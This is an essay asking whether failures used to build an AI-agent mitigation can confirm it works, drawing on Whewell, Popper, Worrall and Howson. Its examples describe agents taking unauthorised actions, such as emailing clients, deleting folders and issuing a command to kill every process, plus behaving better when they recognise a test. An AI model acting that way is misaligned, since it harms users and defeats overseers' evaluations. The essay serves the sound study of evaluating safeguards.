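# Whether evidence used to design a mitigation can confirm that the mitigation works

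## A fix tested on the failures it was built from

When developers find that an AI system misbehaves, they usually build a mitigation, which is a change to the system, its training or its surroundings meant to prevent that kind of failure. They then rerun the cases that failed, and if the failures are gone, they report that the mitigation works. Whether the rerun supports that conclusion is an instance of an older question in the philosophy of science, whether evidence that helped shape a hypothesis can also count in its favour. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the nineteenth century and have not settled it.

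In an invented example, a company has an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks on its own using email, files and other software. Before release, the developers give it 1,000 simulated office tasks. In 40 of them, the agent takes an action that nobody authorised, such as emailing a draft contract to a client when asked only to proofread it, or deleting a colleague's folder to free up space. The developers study 35 of these failures closely and set the other 5 aside unread. They build a mitigation and test it on the 35 tasks. Some still go wrong, so they keep revising the mitigation and rerunning the tasks until the agent gets through all 35 without an unauthorised action. Someone on the team then writes "the mitigation works" in the release notes.

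The 35 failures are design evidence, meaning observations that the developers used to build or adjust the mitigation. The 5 unread failures are fresh evidence, meaning observations that played no part in the design, whenever they were collected. They happened in the same run as the other 35, before work on the mitigation began, but nobody looked at them, so they could not influence it. Philosophers call such evidence "use-novel". The 5 failures also form a small held-out test, which is a set of cases that developers put away before design begins and do not consult until the mitigation is finished.

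### What "it works" can mean

The sentence in the release notes could express three different claims. The *recorded-failures claim* is that the mitigation stops the failures the developers used to build it. The *new-tests claim* is that it lowers the failure rate on new test cases of the same kind, so that another 1,000 simulated office tasks would produce clearly fewer than 40 failures. The *real-use claim* is that it works when people use the agent in real offices with real clients.

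The same rerun can be evidence about one of these claims but not another. One mitigation might be a list that blocks any action matching one of the 35 recorded actions down to the file name and the addressee. Another might be a rule that the agent must ask for approval before it sends anything outside the company or deletes a file that it did not create. If the rule covers all 35 unauthorised actions, both mitigations pass all 35 tasks, but the list does nothing when the next contract has a different name. A score of 35 out of 35 is therefore possible whether the new-tests claim is true or false. To find out which, the developers must either examine the mitigation itself or test it on something else.

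Even the claim that the mitigation works on the recorded failures needs care, because agents of this kind behave partly at random and the same task can go differently on a second run. The developers selected the 35 tasks because the agent had failed at each of them once. If the agent fails at each of these tasks only half the time, about half of them will pass on a rerun without the mitigation. Developers can guard against this by running each task many times, with and without the mitigation.

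The 5 unread failures can help test the new-tests claim, since the developers could not have fitted the mitigation to them. But there are only 5, all from tasks the agent had already failed. The mitigation might also cause problems on the 960 tasks that went well, which only a new run of tasks would reveal. The 5 failures are even weaker evidence about the real-use claim, because they come from the same simulated offices. Real jobs may last longer and involve messier files, and an agent may behave better when it recognises a simulation.

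OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar real case. During limited internal use of a model that can work alone for long periods, the company saw unwanted actions that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one of the misses, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that part of the system, but the command timed out. A footnote adds that the model might not repeat a misaligned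 action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction of the environment is imperfect.

The replay is most relevant to the recorded-failures claim. The real-use claim has separate evidence, since OpenAI restored limited internal access and had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards after several weeks. This is new evidence from real use, but the period was short, the users were internal, and only OpenAI assessed the results. OpenAI also reports that improvements on evaluations built from incidents led to safer behaviour in deployment. If so, design evidence can sometimes help predict behaviour in real use too, but OpenAI gives no figures and acknowledges that test conditions will never perfectly match real use.

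### What it is to confirm a claim

Philosophers of science use "confirm" to mean adding support to a claim, not settling it as in everyday speech. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard definition, on which evidence confirms a claim if the claim is more probable given the evidence than without it. The claim's probability before considering the evidence is its prior probability.

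Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Its most convenient form uses odds, that is, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule follows from the ordinary version of Bayes' theorem. That version says the new probability of a claim equals its prior probability times the probability of the evidence given the claim, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing this equation for the claim by the same equation for its denial cancels the overall probability of the evidence.

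Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new filter stops a certain failure, which is odds of 1 to 9. She has a test that a working filter would pass 90% of the time and a useless filter 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. If the filter passes, the odds rise to 3 to 9 and the probability rises from 10% to 25%. The pass confirms the claim that the filter works, in the sense of making it more probable, but the claim is still probably false. If a useless filter were just as likely to pass as a working one, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 9.

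The ratio depends on both the evidence and the claim, so the 35 passes have a different ratio for each of the three claims. If the recorded failures recur at all reliably, a mitigation that did nothing would be unlikely to pass all 35 tasks, so the passes strongly support the recorded-failures claim. For the new-tests claim, the main rival explanation is a narrow mitigation like the list. It would pass the 35 tasks as surely as the approval rule does, so the ratio against it is 1. Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take the possibility of a narrow mitigation, and about whether it matters that the developers kept revising until everything passed.

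### Training, filters and rules

The danger of narrowness depends partly on how the developers made the mitigation. A language model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine what it outputs for any input. In training, a procedure compares the model's output with the output the developers want, or scores it, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. After enough repetitions the outputs become good, without anyone having written down a rule for the model to follow. The developers in the example could make their mitigation this way by supplying the behaviour they wanted in each of the 35 tasks and continuing the training until the agent behaved accordingly.

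A filter or a rule works from outside. It leaves the weights alone and checks an action before the action takes effect. If the developers wrote it by hand they can also read it, and anyone who reads the list will see that it misses the next contract. Weights are not legible in that way. After further training the agent may have learned to ask for permission, or it may have learned what to do in 35 particular situations, and the developers cannot simply look to see which. (A filter that is itself a trained model has the same drawback.)

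In *State of the field*, a survey of the debate over prediction, Douglas and Magnus use an example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, in which a neural network learns from sonar data to tell rocks from mines. If the network has too much internal structure, its weights can in effect store each training example, and it then does well on those examples and badly on new ones. A simpler network has no room for this and can succeed only by finding a general pattern. Overfitting means fitting the accidents of the cases at hand so closely that performance on new cases suffers. A modern language model certainly has room to store 35 office tasks. Very large networks often do find general patterns, but the 35 passes cannot rule out that the model stored the tasks instead. Handwritten rules can overfit too, as the list does, but a reader can spot the overfitting in them.

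### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

Douglas and Magnus begin their survey by imagining three scientists. The first makes a new prediction from her theory, tests it and is right. The second collects some evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third does the same as the second, but collects her evidence in secret and then presents the result she already has as a prediction. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated, but it is surprisingly hard to say what she has cheated about. If fitting a theory to known evidence supports it as well as a successful prediction does, she has lied only about the order of events, which doesn't bear on the theory. In the office example, a developer would be doing the same thing if he read the 5 unread failures, adjusted the mitigation to them, and then presented them as a held-out test.

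William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science writing in the 1840s, thought that prediction carries special weight. A hypothesis, he held, ought to foretell phenomena that nobody has yet observed, at least those of the same kind as the ones that prompted it, and when it does so the agreement cannot be the work of chance. He rated it higher still when a hypothesis turned out to fit facts of a *different* kind from those its author had in mind, as when Newton's gravitation, which he had inferred from the disturbances in the motions of the moon and planets, also accounted for the precession of the equinoxes. (The distance between new test cases and real use is a modest version of the same step.)

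John Stuart Mill denied this. He wrote in 1843 that fulfilled predictions impress the ignorant, and that it is strange for scientific thinkers to give them much weight. If a theory of light already agrees with many facts, it is no surprise that it agrees with one more, and it may still be false. John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill in 1921 and called the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He also explained why it seems real, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data commonly have some other ground for it, and that ground and the data together make the hypothesis stronger. A mere guess gains nothing from having come first. For the agent, this means that the approval rule may well deserve more trust than the list, because there are general reasons to expect it to work, but it would deserve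 just as much trust if the developers had thought of it after reading all 40 failures.

Four views have since developed. Ronald Giere and others hold that facts used to make a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it and so give it no support, though milder versions of this view allow such support on certain conditions. Bayesians such as Colin Howson reply that support depends on how probable the evidence is on the claim and on its rivals, and that the order of design and evidence does not matter in itself. A third group judges evidence by the quality of the test, and would count the 35 passes in favour of a claim only if the rerun would probably have gone worse had the claim been false. Patrick Maher treats successful prediction as a sign that the predictor has a reliable method. On his view, if the finished mitigation also stopped the 5 unread failures, this would be evidence that the developers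 have a reliable way of building mitigations, and so indirectly evidence for the one they built.

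## The view that evidence used in design gives no support, or only conditional support

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the escape of a substance they called phlogiston. On their theory, a metal that turns to powder when heated in air has lost phlogiston, so the powder should weigh less than the metal, but it weighs more. A few defenders answered that phlogiston has negative weight, so losing it makes a substance heavier. This made the theory fit the measured weights, but hardly anyone has thought that the fit supported the theory.

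The strict view of design evidence generalises this reaction. It holds that if someone picks a hypothesis because it yields a certain observation, that observation cannot support the hypothesis, however good the fit. Philosophers reached this view by trying to explain what is wrong with repairs like negative weight, and then to identify which evidence is free of that fault.

### What makes a repair ad hoc

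Such repairs are usually called *ad hoc*, Latin for "for this". In ordinary English the term describes only the motive for a repair, which can hardly be a fault, since most useful repairs in science and software begin with a known difficulty. Karl Popper, who made testability the mark of a scientific theory, used a narrower definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He called a hypothesis ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and also cannot be tested independently of that difficulty. The claim that phlogiston has negative weight meets this definition, at least while nobody can collect phlogiston and weigh it. The list in the office example also meets it, because the list blocks the 35 recorded actions and has no consequences for any other action.

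Popper gave two reasons for distrusting ad hoc hypotheses. The first was that they are circular, because the hypothesis explains the observation and the observation is the only reason to believe the hypothesis. This argument is weak, since explaining something and being evidence for it are different relations, and a circle would need the same relation to run both ways. The second was that an ad hoc repair makes a theory less testable, because it removes an observation that would have refuted the theory and adds no new prediction. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, doubts that this holds in general. Suppose someone believes that all bread nourishes, learns of harmful bread from one region of France, and now believes that all bread nourishes except bread from that region. The new belief is no harder to test than the old one.

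Popper's own example also turned out badly for him. Nineteenth-century physicists took light to be a wave in an ether that fills all space, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves out and back along two arms at right angles, and compared the travel times. If each arm has length L, light moves through the ether at speed c and the earth at speed v, the times should be:

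along the earth's motion: (2L/c) ÷ (1 − v²/c²)

across the earth's motion: (2L/c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

If the Earth moves through the ether, light should take longer to travel out and back along the direction of motion than across it. Turning Michelson and Morley's apparatus should therefore have shifted the interference pattern made by the two halves of its split light beam, but they found no such shift. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), which makes the two travel times equal.

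Popper cited this contraction as a hypothesis that nobody could test independently, but the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it has a testable consequence of its own. After the shrinkage both times equal (2L/c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²), which still depends on v. If one arm is longer than the other, the difference between the two times should therefore change as the earth's speed through the ether changes. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this change and did not find it. Popper conceded that the contraction had been testable, though he maintained that it was less so than Einstein's special relativity. The physicists of the time had a different objection, which was that the contraction was contrived. Schindler documents that Einstein and Michelson both complained of this, and that Lorentz admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was somewhat artificial.

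Elie Zahar, a philosopher of physics, distinguished three grades of ad hocness in 1973. A hypothesis is ad hoc₁ if it has no new consequences compared with the theory it replaces. It is ad hoc₂ if it has new consequences but nobody has verified any of them, either because nobody has tried or because the tests failed. It is ad hoc₃ if it departs from the spirit of its research programme. A research programme is a family of theories built on one core idea, together with guidance on how to develop them. On this scheme the contraction was never ad hoc₁, but it was ad hoc₂ both before and after Kennedy and Thorndike's experiment.

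The grades apply fairly easily to the office agent. The list is ad hoc₁. The rule that the agent must ask for approval before it sends anything outside the company is ad hoc₂ until someone tries it on tasks that the developers did not study. If the team's whole approach is to teach the agent to ask permission, hiding one client's address from it to get rid of one persistent failure would be ad hoc₃.

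Pure cases of the lowest grade are rare in real science. *Adhocness and Content-Increase* (Worrall 2003) gives an example from Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that a comet expelled by Jupiter caused the parting of the Red Sea and other biblical catastrophes before becoming the planet Venus. Other cultures should have recorded upheavals on that scale, but several literate ones left no such records. Velikovsky replied that these cultures had suffered collective amnesia, and he identified which ones had suffered it by their lack of records. His hypothesis is thus a list of exceptions copied from the data, much like the list of blocked actions.

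Jarrett Leplin took the charge of ad hocness to be more about the theory under repair than about the repair. On his reading, the charge means that the hypothesis lacks support and hides deep problems in a theory that needs rebuilding. This fits Einstein's complaint about the contraction, since he blamed the ether theory. It also fits the neutrino, which Wolfgang Pauli postulated in 1930 to save the conservation of energy. Physicists detected the particle in 1956, so a hypothesis can look like a rescue and still be true. Schindler objects that Leplin's conditions require the theory to have further, connected problems, so they cannot apply to a theory with only one anomaly. But Leplin's reading, unlike the other definitions, captures why a reviewer might dislike the list of 35 prohibitions. The reviewer is probably worried about the agent, which seems to have no general grasp of what its user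 has authorised.

Schindler proposes that a repair is ad hoc when neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it rather than its denial. Some Bayesians make a similar point by saying that an ad hoc hypothesis has a low prior probability. Schindler supports his proposal with the example of Neptune, which Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams postulated to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers did not regard the planet as ad hoc even before anyone had seen it, because Newtonian theory gave them a reason to expect that an unseen planet would disturb Uranus in this way. If Schindler is right, a repair can avoid being ad hoc without any test beyond the case that prompted it, but this leaves open whether that case can count as evidence for the repair.

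### From "not yet known" to "not used"

Popper (1934), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, held that a hypothesis can be tested empirically only after someone has advanced it. He later added that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. On this standard, evidence must be new in time. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, at first required a novel fact to be "hitherto unexpected". *On Novel Facts* points out that this is a demanding condition, because the fact must be improbable given accepted knowledge as well as unknown. Lakatos then relaxed the condition to let old facts count if a programme explained them in a new way.

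*Objectivity in confirmation* (Votsis 2013) sets out a sensible rationale for requiring temporal novelty, or newness in time. Nobody can shape a hypothesis to fit a fact that nobody yet knows. But the requirement also excludes evidence that scientists value highly. The standard example is the orbit of Mercury, whose perihelion, the point nearest the sun, advances about 43 seconds of arc a century faster than Newtonian theory allows. Astronomers had known of this excess for more than fifty years when Einstein showed in 1915 that his general theory of relativity yields it. If only new facts count, this success gives the theory no support. Yet physicists took it as one of the best reasons to believe the theory, which could easily have given a different figure.

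Zahar therefore proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it did not belong to the problem that the hypothesis was meant to solve. His example was Mercury's orbit, which he counted as novel because Einstein had not used it to build his theory. Michael Gardner noticed in 1982 that this was a different idea, since a fact can belong to a problem without being used to solve it. Gardner called the second idea *use-novelty*, and it became the standard one.

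The 5 unread failures are novel in only one of these senses, which is that nobody used them. They are not new in time, because the developers recorded them before starting work and knew that each had ended in an unauthorised action. They also belong to the problem the developers set out to solve, since the aim was to stop unauthorised actions of every kind.

Use-novelty is harder to check than newness in time. A theorist who knows of a result may tailor a theory to it without noticing, so Gardner thought that in practice one must ask what the theorist knew. Similarly, a developer who has glanced through the 5 failures may sincerely believe that they did not influence him, but he cannot show it. Developers can avoid this problem by setting cases aside unread.

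Even Mercury's perihelion, the case that prompted the change, may not be use-novel. Votsis mentions two letters, cited by the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour, in which Einstein wrote that he chose between versions of his theory partly by whether they got Mercury right. If so, Einstein did use the perihelion, and on a strict reading of use-novelty it doesn't support general relativity, although philosophers introduced use-novelty to protect that support. One could accept this result, but it seems odd that Mercury's weight as evidence should depend on what Einstein checked his drafts against, since general relativity contains no adjustable number that he could have set to produce 43 seconds of arc.

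### The null-support thesis

The strictest view is that evidence can never support a theory that was built to fit it, because the theory was built that way. Hudson (2006) traces the label "Null-Support Thesis" to the Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson, who rejects the thesis but found it as far back as Bacon and Descartes. Popper and Lakatos also held it, but this meant less than it seems to, because they did not think that successful predictions made a theory more probable either. The thesis matters only for people who think that predictions can confirm a theory and fitted data cannot.

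Ronald Giere, one of them, gave the best-known argument. He wrote in 1984 that if a scientist uses known facts to construct a model, those facts are built into the resulting hypothesis and "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so the fit is no evidence that the hypothesis is true. In the office example, any version of the mitigation that failed one of the 35 tasks went back for more work, so the release notes could not have included a failure on any of them.

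Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome. An experiment has several possible results, and the outcome is the one that occurred. A measurement of the excess in Mercury's motion, for example, might have found 20 seconds of arc, or 43, or none. Howson argued that although an experiment might have come out differently, it makes no sense to speak of the chance that its outcome had of refuting the hypothesis. The content of a finished hypothesis is fixed, so a given fact either contradicts it or does not, regardless of who devised the hypothesis or how. In the agent's case, the experiment is the rerun, which could have ended in failures as earlier reruns did, and the outcome is the 35 passes.

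Howson is right about the wording, but Giere's idea still applies to the developers' procedure, which could not have turned out badly. Whatever the 35 failures had been like, the developers would have kept adjusting the mitigation until it handled them, or given up and released nothing. Any mitigation they announced was therefore guaranteed a perfect score on those failures. Howson can accept this and deny that it matters, because the claim under test is about the mitigation, not how the developers arrived at it. He also offered counterexamples to the null-support thesis, the best known being an estimate of an urn's contents based on a sample drawn from it. (Deborah Mayo, who judges evidence by the severity of the test, accepts that procedures matter but thinks Giere asked about the wrong probability.) Howson concludes only that fitted evidence can sometimes give support, which leaves room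 for many cases in which it gives none.

A broader objection to every version of use-novelty is that it makes support depend on what went on in the theorist's mind, which does not affect whether the theory is true. Leplin wrote that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions do not seem to bear on the theory's standing in the way that use-novelty requires. Alan Musgrave made the point with two scientists who reach the same theory, only one of whom used a certain result. Use-novelty seems to imply that the result supports the theory only when it is proposed by the scientist who did not use the result. The same problem arises if two teams write identical approval rules for the same agent, one after reading all 40 failures and the other after reading 35. The two rules will have the same effects wherever they are used, so it is hard to believe that the last 5 failures are evidence for one and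 not for the other.

### Fixing the wavelength of sodium light

John Worrall, who studied with Lakatos and has defended a form of use-novelty since the 1970s, accepts much of this criticism. *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006) begins from the fact that scientists routinely use data to build theories and could not do without it. Worrall's main example is the wavelength of the yellow light that sodium gives off. The wave theory of light implies that this light has some wavelength but does not specify its value. A physicist could guess values and test each in turn forever, so the sensible course is to measure something from which the wavelength can be deduced.

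One such measurement uses two narrow slits. Light that passes through both produces bright and dark bands, called fringes, on a screen behind them. Let d be the distance between the slits, D the distance from the slits to the screen, and X the distance from the central bright fringe to the next one. The wave theory, with a couple of idealisations, gives the wavelength λ as:

λ = dX ÷ √(X² + D²)

Suppose the slits are 0.1 millimetres apart, the screen is 1,000 millimetres away and the next bright fringe is 5.89 millimetres from the centre. The square root is then within 0.02 of 1,000, and the wavelength comes to 0.000589 millimetres. The physicist now has the specific theory that light is a wave *and* that sodium light has this wavelength.

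Does the measurement support the specific theory? For someone who already accepts that light is a wave, it does so about as strongly as evidence can, because the wavelength follows from the measurement and the wave theory by deduction, apart from experimental error. But the measured distance gives no reason to accept the wave theory in the first place. Had the fringe been 4 or 7 millimetres from the centre, the physicist would simply have written down another wavelength. (That there are fringes at all is a separate fact, and one that did count for the wave theory.)

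Worrall compares this with an argument by Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist, who suggested that God had created the rocks with the fossils already in them. Someone who is certain that God made the world recently, and much as it now is, can deduce from the fossils that God made them too. This deduction has the same logical form as the physicist's, and the fossils support Gosse's version of creationism just as firmly for anyone who already accepts the general doctrine, but they give nobody else a reason to accept it. The physicist is in a better position only because the wave theory had good evidence of other kinds before anyone measured the light from sodium.

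Worrall therefore distinguishes two kinds of confirmation. Evidence confirms a specific theory *conditionally* if the specific theory follows, or nearly follows, from the evidence together with a more general theory. Anyone who accepts the evidence should then have about as much confidence in the specific theory as in the general one. Before the measurement, a physicist might have been fairly sure that light is a wave without knowing the wavelength of sodium light. After it, the physicist should be about as sure of the wavelength as of the wave theory. Evidence confirms a specific theory *unconditionally* if the theory entails the evidence and the scientist developed it from the general theory independently of that evidence. Such evidence also supports the general theory.

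The sodium example can also provide support of the second kind. Once the wavelength is fixed, the theory predicts the pattern that sodium light should make after passing through a single slit, with nothing left to adjust. If the slit is 0.2 millimetres wide and the screen is again 1,000 millimetres away, the first dark band should lie just over 2.9 millimetres from the centre. If the band is there, the result supports the wave theory itself, because if the theory were mistaken, there would be no particular reason for a wavelength taken from the first experiment to give the right result in the second.

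The discovery of Neptune is a similar success. Le Verrier and Adams used the orbit of Uranus to work out where a new planet had to be if Newtonian theory was correct, and this gave the planet conditional support. When astronomers saw Neptune, the observation supported Newtonian theory too. In 1859, Le Verrier tried the same method on Mercury. As Worrall recounts, he explained the excess motion of Mercury's perihelion by proposing another planet, Vulcan, closer to the sun, but astronomers who searched for Vulcan during eclipses never found it. Both proposals fitted the data they were based on, and the quality of the fit did not show which planet existed.

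### Evidence that a theory does not need

Scientists can also get unconditional support from facts they have known all along. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but every couple of years it moves westward for some weeks. In Ptolemy's astronomy the earth stands still, and a planet that simply circled the earth would never turn back. Ptolemy therefore had Mars move on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travelled round the earth on a large one. If the small circle has a suitable size and speed, Mars moves westward at the right times. This motion gives the arrangement conditional support, because an astronomer who is sure that the earth stands still has to adopt something like it. It gives no reason to think that the earth stands still.

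In Copernicus's system the earth and Mars both circle the sun, and the earth moves faster on a smaller orbit. Every so often it overtakes Mars, which then appears to slide backwards, much as a slower car seems to do from the window of a faster one. The backward motion follows from the basic idea and from the relative speeds of the planets, and Copernicus did not have to add anything to obtain it. On Worrall's account it therefore supports the sun-centred theory unconditionally, although astronomers had known about it for many centuries. (This concerns the fact that planets turn back. To get the exact positions right, Copernicus needed epicycles as well.)

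Ptolemy's system gains unconditional support from the brightness of Mars. With the epicycle set to fit the planet's backward motion, the system places Mars nearest the earth during that motion, so Mars should look brightest then, and it does. The backward motion itself gives Ptolemy's system no unconditional support, because it was used to set the epicycle, whereas Copernicus's system gains support from both the motion and the brightness.

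Even when a fact "drops naturally out" of a theory, as Worrall puts it, the theory needs further assumptions to imply that fact. Worrall concedes that one could combine Copernicus's system with the contrived assumption that Mars makes small movements of its own which exactly cancel the effect of Earth overtaking it. The system would then imply no backward motion. So the fact follows from the core idea together with *natural* assumptions, and Votsis complains that Worrall says very little about what makes an assumption natural. This gap also matters in engineering, because people who have worked on a fix for a long time tend to find its assumptions natural.

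Worrall's answer to the objection about intentions rests on this contrast between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Support depends on whether the data are *needed* to get from the general theory to the specific one, not on anyone's state of mind. Suppose that one physicist measures the fringes to find the wavelength of sodium light and another guesses the same value by luck. The fringes support the wave theory no better in the second case, because the theory does not imply that value and a measurement would have been needed to supply it. If a theory does imply a certain value, but a scientist overlooks this and reads the value off the data, the data still support the theory unconditionally. This also resolves the puzzle about the perihelion of Mercury. Einstein may well have checked his drafts against it, but he did not need it to set any quantity in the finished theory.

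Votsis argues that Worrall's account still lets accidents of history affect confirmation. A physicist could have fixed the wavelength with a single slit and then predicted the result for two slits. The specific theory would be the same, but the single-slit result would now give only conditional support and the two-slit result unconditional support, which reverses the earlier verdict. Worrall had considered this case and answered that nothing important changes, because in either order the wave theory uses one result to fix the wavelength and correctly predicts the other. Votsis finds this answer evasive, because Worrall had said that the same theory and the same evidence must always give the same confirmation, yet his principles give two verdicts on each experiment, depending on the order. The criticism seems correct, but it matters less for judging how well the general theory is supported,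 because the total support is the same in either order.

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall restated his view that it does not matter whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argued that Patrick Maher's rival account, properly analysed, is a less well formulated version of his own. From the start, he has limited his claims to theories that strictly imply their evidence. Claims about an AI agent are mostly about failure rates, so his account applies to them by analogy, and it does not address how *strongly* a given number of passes supports a mitigation.

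### The 35 passes

On the null-support thesis, the 35 passes provide no support. That is reasonable for the new-tests claim, at least for the list, but much less reasonable for the recorded-failures claim, since running those 35 tasks is the obvious way to find out whether the mitigation stops those 35 failures. A defender of the thesis could recommend running the tasks another twenty times after the developers have finished. The extra runs would be fresh evidence, because no one could have used them in the design, and they would support the recorded-failures claim even on the strict view. But they would give little support to the new-tests claim, because the developers had already fitted the mitigation to the same 35 tasks.

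Applying Worrall's account requires separating the general approach from the particular version. For the approval rule, the approach is the idea that the agent does harm when it acts on its own judgement in matters that belong to its user, and that making it ask first will prevent this. The version fixes the details, such as which actions require approval and whether an email to a former colleague counts as leaving the company. The developers needed the 35 failures to settle such details. So the passes show that anyone who believes in asking for approval should adopt something like this version, but they give no reason to believe in the approach itself. There may be plenty of evidence for it elsewhere. Companies have long required a second signature on large payments, and similar rules may have worked on other agents. Experience with such rules can also reveal problems that 35 simulated tasks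 are unlikely to reveal, such as people's tendency to stop reading requests for approval when they receive many of them.

The list also has an approach behind it, which is that the actions worth blocking are the ones that have already happened. No evidence outside the 35 failures supports this idea. The passes support the list as firmly as the fossils support Gosse's theory, but only on the condition that the idea is right, so a developer who doubts it learns nothing from them.

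Worrall's view differs from the strict view on failures that the developers read but did not need. Suppose that the team had written the approval rule after studying 12 failures, and that it then covered the other 23 without any change. On the strict view, whether the 23 support the approach depends on whether the developers had already read them. Worrall would count them as unconditional support if the approach and the first 12 were enough to arrive at the rule, whether or not the developers had read the rest. In the example, the developers kept revising the rule, so at least some of the later failures went into it, and those give conditional support at best. Someone would have to use the record of revisions to work out which failures changed the rule and which it already covered.

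If the mitigation is further training, no one can tell from the weights which of the 35 tasks the result depended on, but the developers could investigate by training a copy of the agent on 20 randomly chosen tasks and testing it on the other 15. If the copy passes them, the training method did not need those 15 tasks to handle them, and the result is evidence for the method even though the developers had read all 35. If it fails most of them, the perfect score on the full set probably came from memorizing the answers.

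## The Bayesian view that the order of design and evidence does not matter in itself

Giere and Worrall both examine how a hypothesis came to have its details. Bayesians think this history matters only if it changes the prior probability of the claim or either of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, which are called likelihoods.

Bayes' rule uses only these three numbers and has no input for when or why someone made the claim. Two people who agree on all three must reach the same answer, even if only one of them knew the evidence before thinking of the claim.

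A standard case is Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher who in 1885 found a formula for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off:

λ = 364.56 × n² ÷ (n² − 4) nanometres

Balmer's formula gives the four lines he had studied when n is 3, 4, 5 and 6, and lines he did not know about when n is higher. Howson's *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1988) opens with Carl Hempel's question of whether these further lines would have confirmed the formula just as strongly if Balmer had had them among his data. For a Bayesian the answer is yes, provided that the formula is the same. When n is 7, the formula gives a line at about 397 nanometres. Neither that value nor the chance of finding a line there if the formula is wrong depends on which data Balmer had. With more data he might have produced a more complicated formula, but that would have been a different hypothesis.

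Howson and the physicist and historian Allan Franklin told a similar story about Dmitri Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict three unknown elements. They imagined that he had devised the table privately, published it only after others had discovered the elements, and later revealed that he had foreseen them. They argued that this revelation should not change how well the elements support the table. Hudson (2006) replies in *Howson on Novel Prediction* that the story shows only that newness in time does not matter. Mendeleev did not use the three elements to build his table in either version of the story, so they are use-novel in both. Hudson is right, so Howson needed a different example to show that *used* evidence can give support.

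### Howson's urn

An urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour, puts it back, and repeats this many times. If r of her k draws are black, she proposes that the proportion of black tickets is close to r/k, within a margin that depends on k. She has built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, yet the draws support it very well. Howson used this example against the null-support thesis in a 1990 paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it.

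Suppose she makes 1,000 draws and 620 are black, so she estimates that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. If she began by treating every proportion as equally probable, the probability that the true proportion lay in this range was 6% before the draws and is about 95% after them. It rises because 620 black draws are far more likely if the proportion is near 62% than if it is 50%. Thomas Bayes, after whom the rule is named, worked out the mathematics of such cases in an essay published in 1763.

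Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, gives an even simpler version in which someone takes every ball out of an urn and counts the colours. The count entails the proportion of each colour, so it supports a claim about those proportions as strongly as evidence can, even though the claim was read off the count.

Apart from the agent's randomness, running all 35 recorded tasks is like emptying the urn, so the passes support the recorded-failures claim even though the developers fitted the mitigation to those tasks. The new-tests claim is about undrawn tickets, and a sample can support it only with an assumption about how the draws work. In Howson's example, every draw has the same chance of being black, and no draw affects another. (Statisticians call such draws Bernoulli trials.) If the black tickets were slightly sticky and clung to the hand, 62% could be badly wrong, and a thousand more draws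 would repeat the error.

The urn example refutes the null-support thesis but is largely compatible with Worrall's position. He can say that the draws support the estimate *conditionally*, for anyone who already trusts this model of the draws. Howson was criticizing Worrall's 1978 claim that the consequences used in constructing a theory fail to count in its support. Howson calls the reasoning behind that claim a non sequitur, because data can fail to support a general idea and still support the version fitted to them. Worrall's later distinction between conditional and unconditional confirmation allows for this.

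In the office example, the estimate of the agent's failure rate without the mitigation is like the estimate for the urn. The agent failed at 40 of 1,000 tasks, so the rate is probably between 3% and 5%. The developers got that figure from the data, and it is well supported as long as new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. Producing the 35 passes, however, was more like drawing 35 black tickets, painting them white and putting them back, and nobody can estimate the colour of the remaining tickets from the painted ones.

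### Ad hoc hypotheses as improbable hypotheses

If fitting a hypothesis to the data is not a fault in itself, Bayesians need another explanation of what is wrong with a repair like negative weight. They can draw on Keynes's remark about prediction and say that a hypothesis devised only to fit the data usually has no other support, so it starts with a lower prior probability.

There is also a general reason why adding details costs something:

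probability of (core idea and detail) = probability of core idea × probability of detail if the core idea is true

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so the core idea with the detail can never be more probable than the core idea alone. Suppose a developer is 60% confident that asking for approval is the right approach. If it is, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the company's email domain is the right boundary between inside and outside. She should then be 30% confident in the rule with that boundary. Each further exception lowers the figure, unless she is certain that the exception is right.

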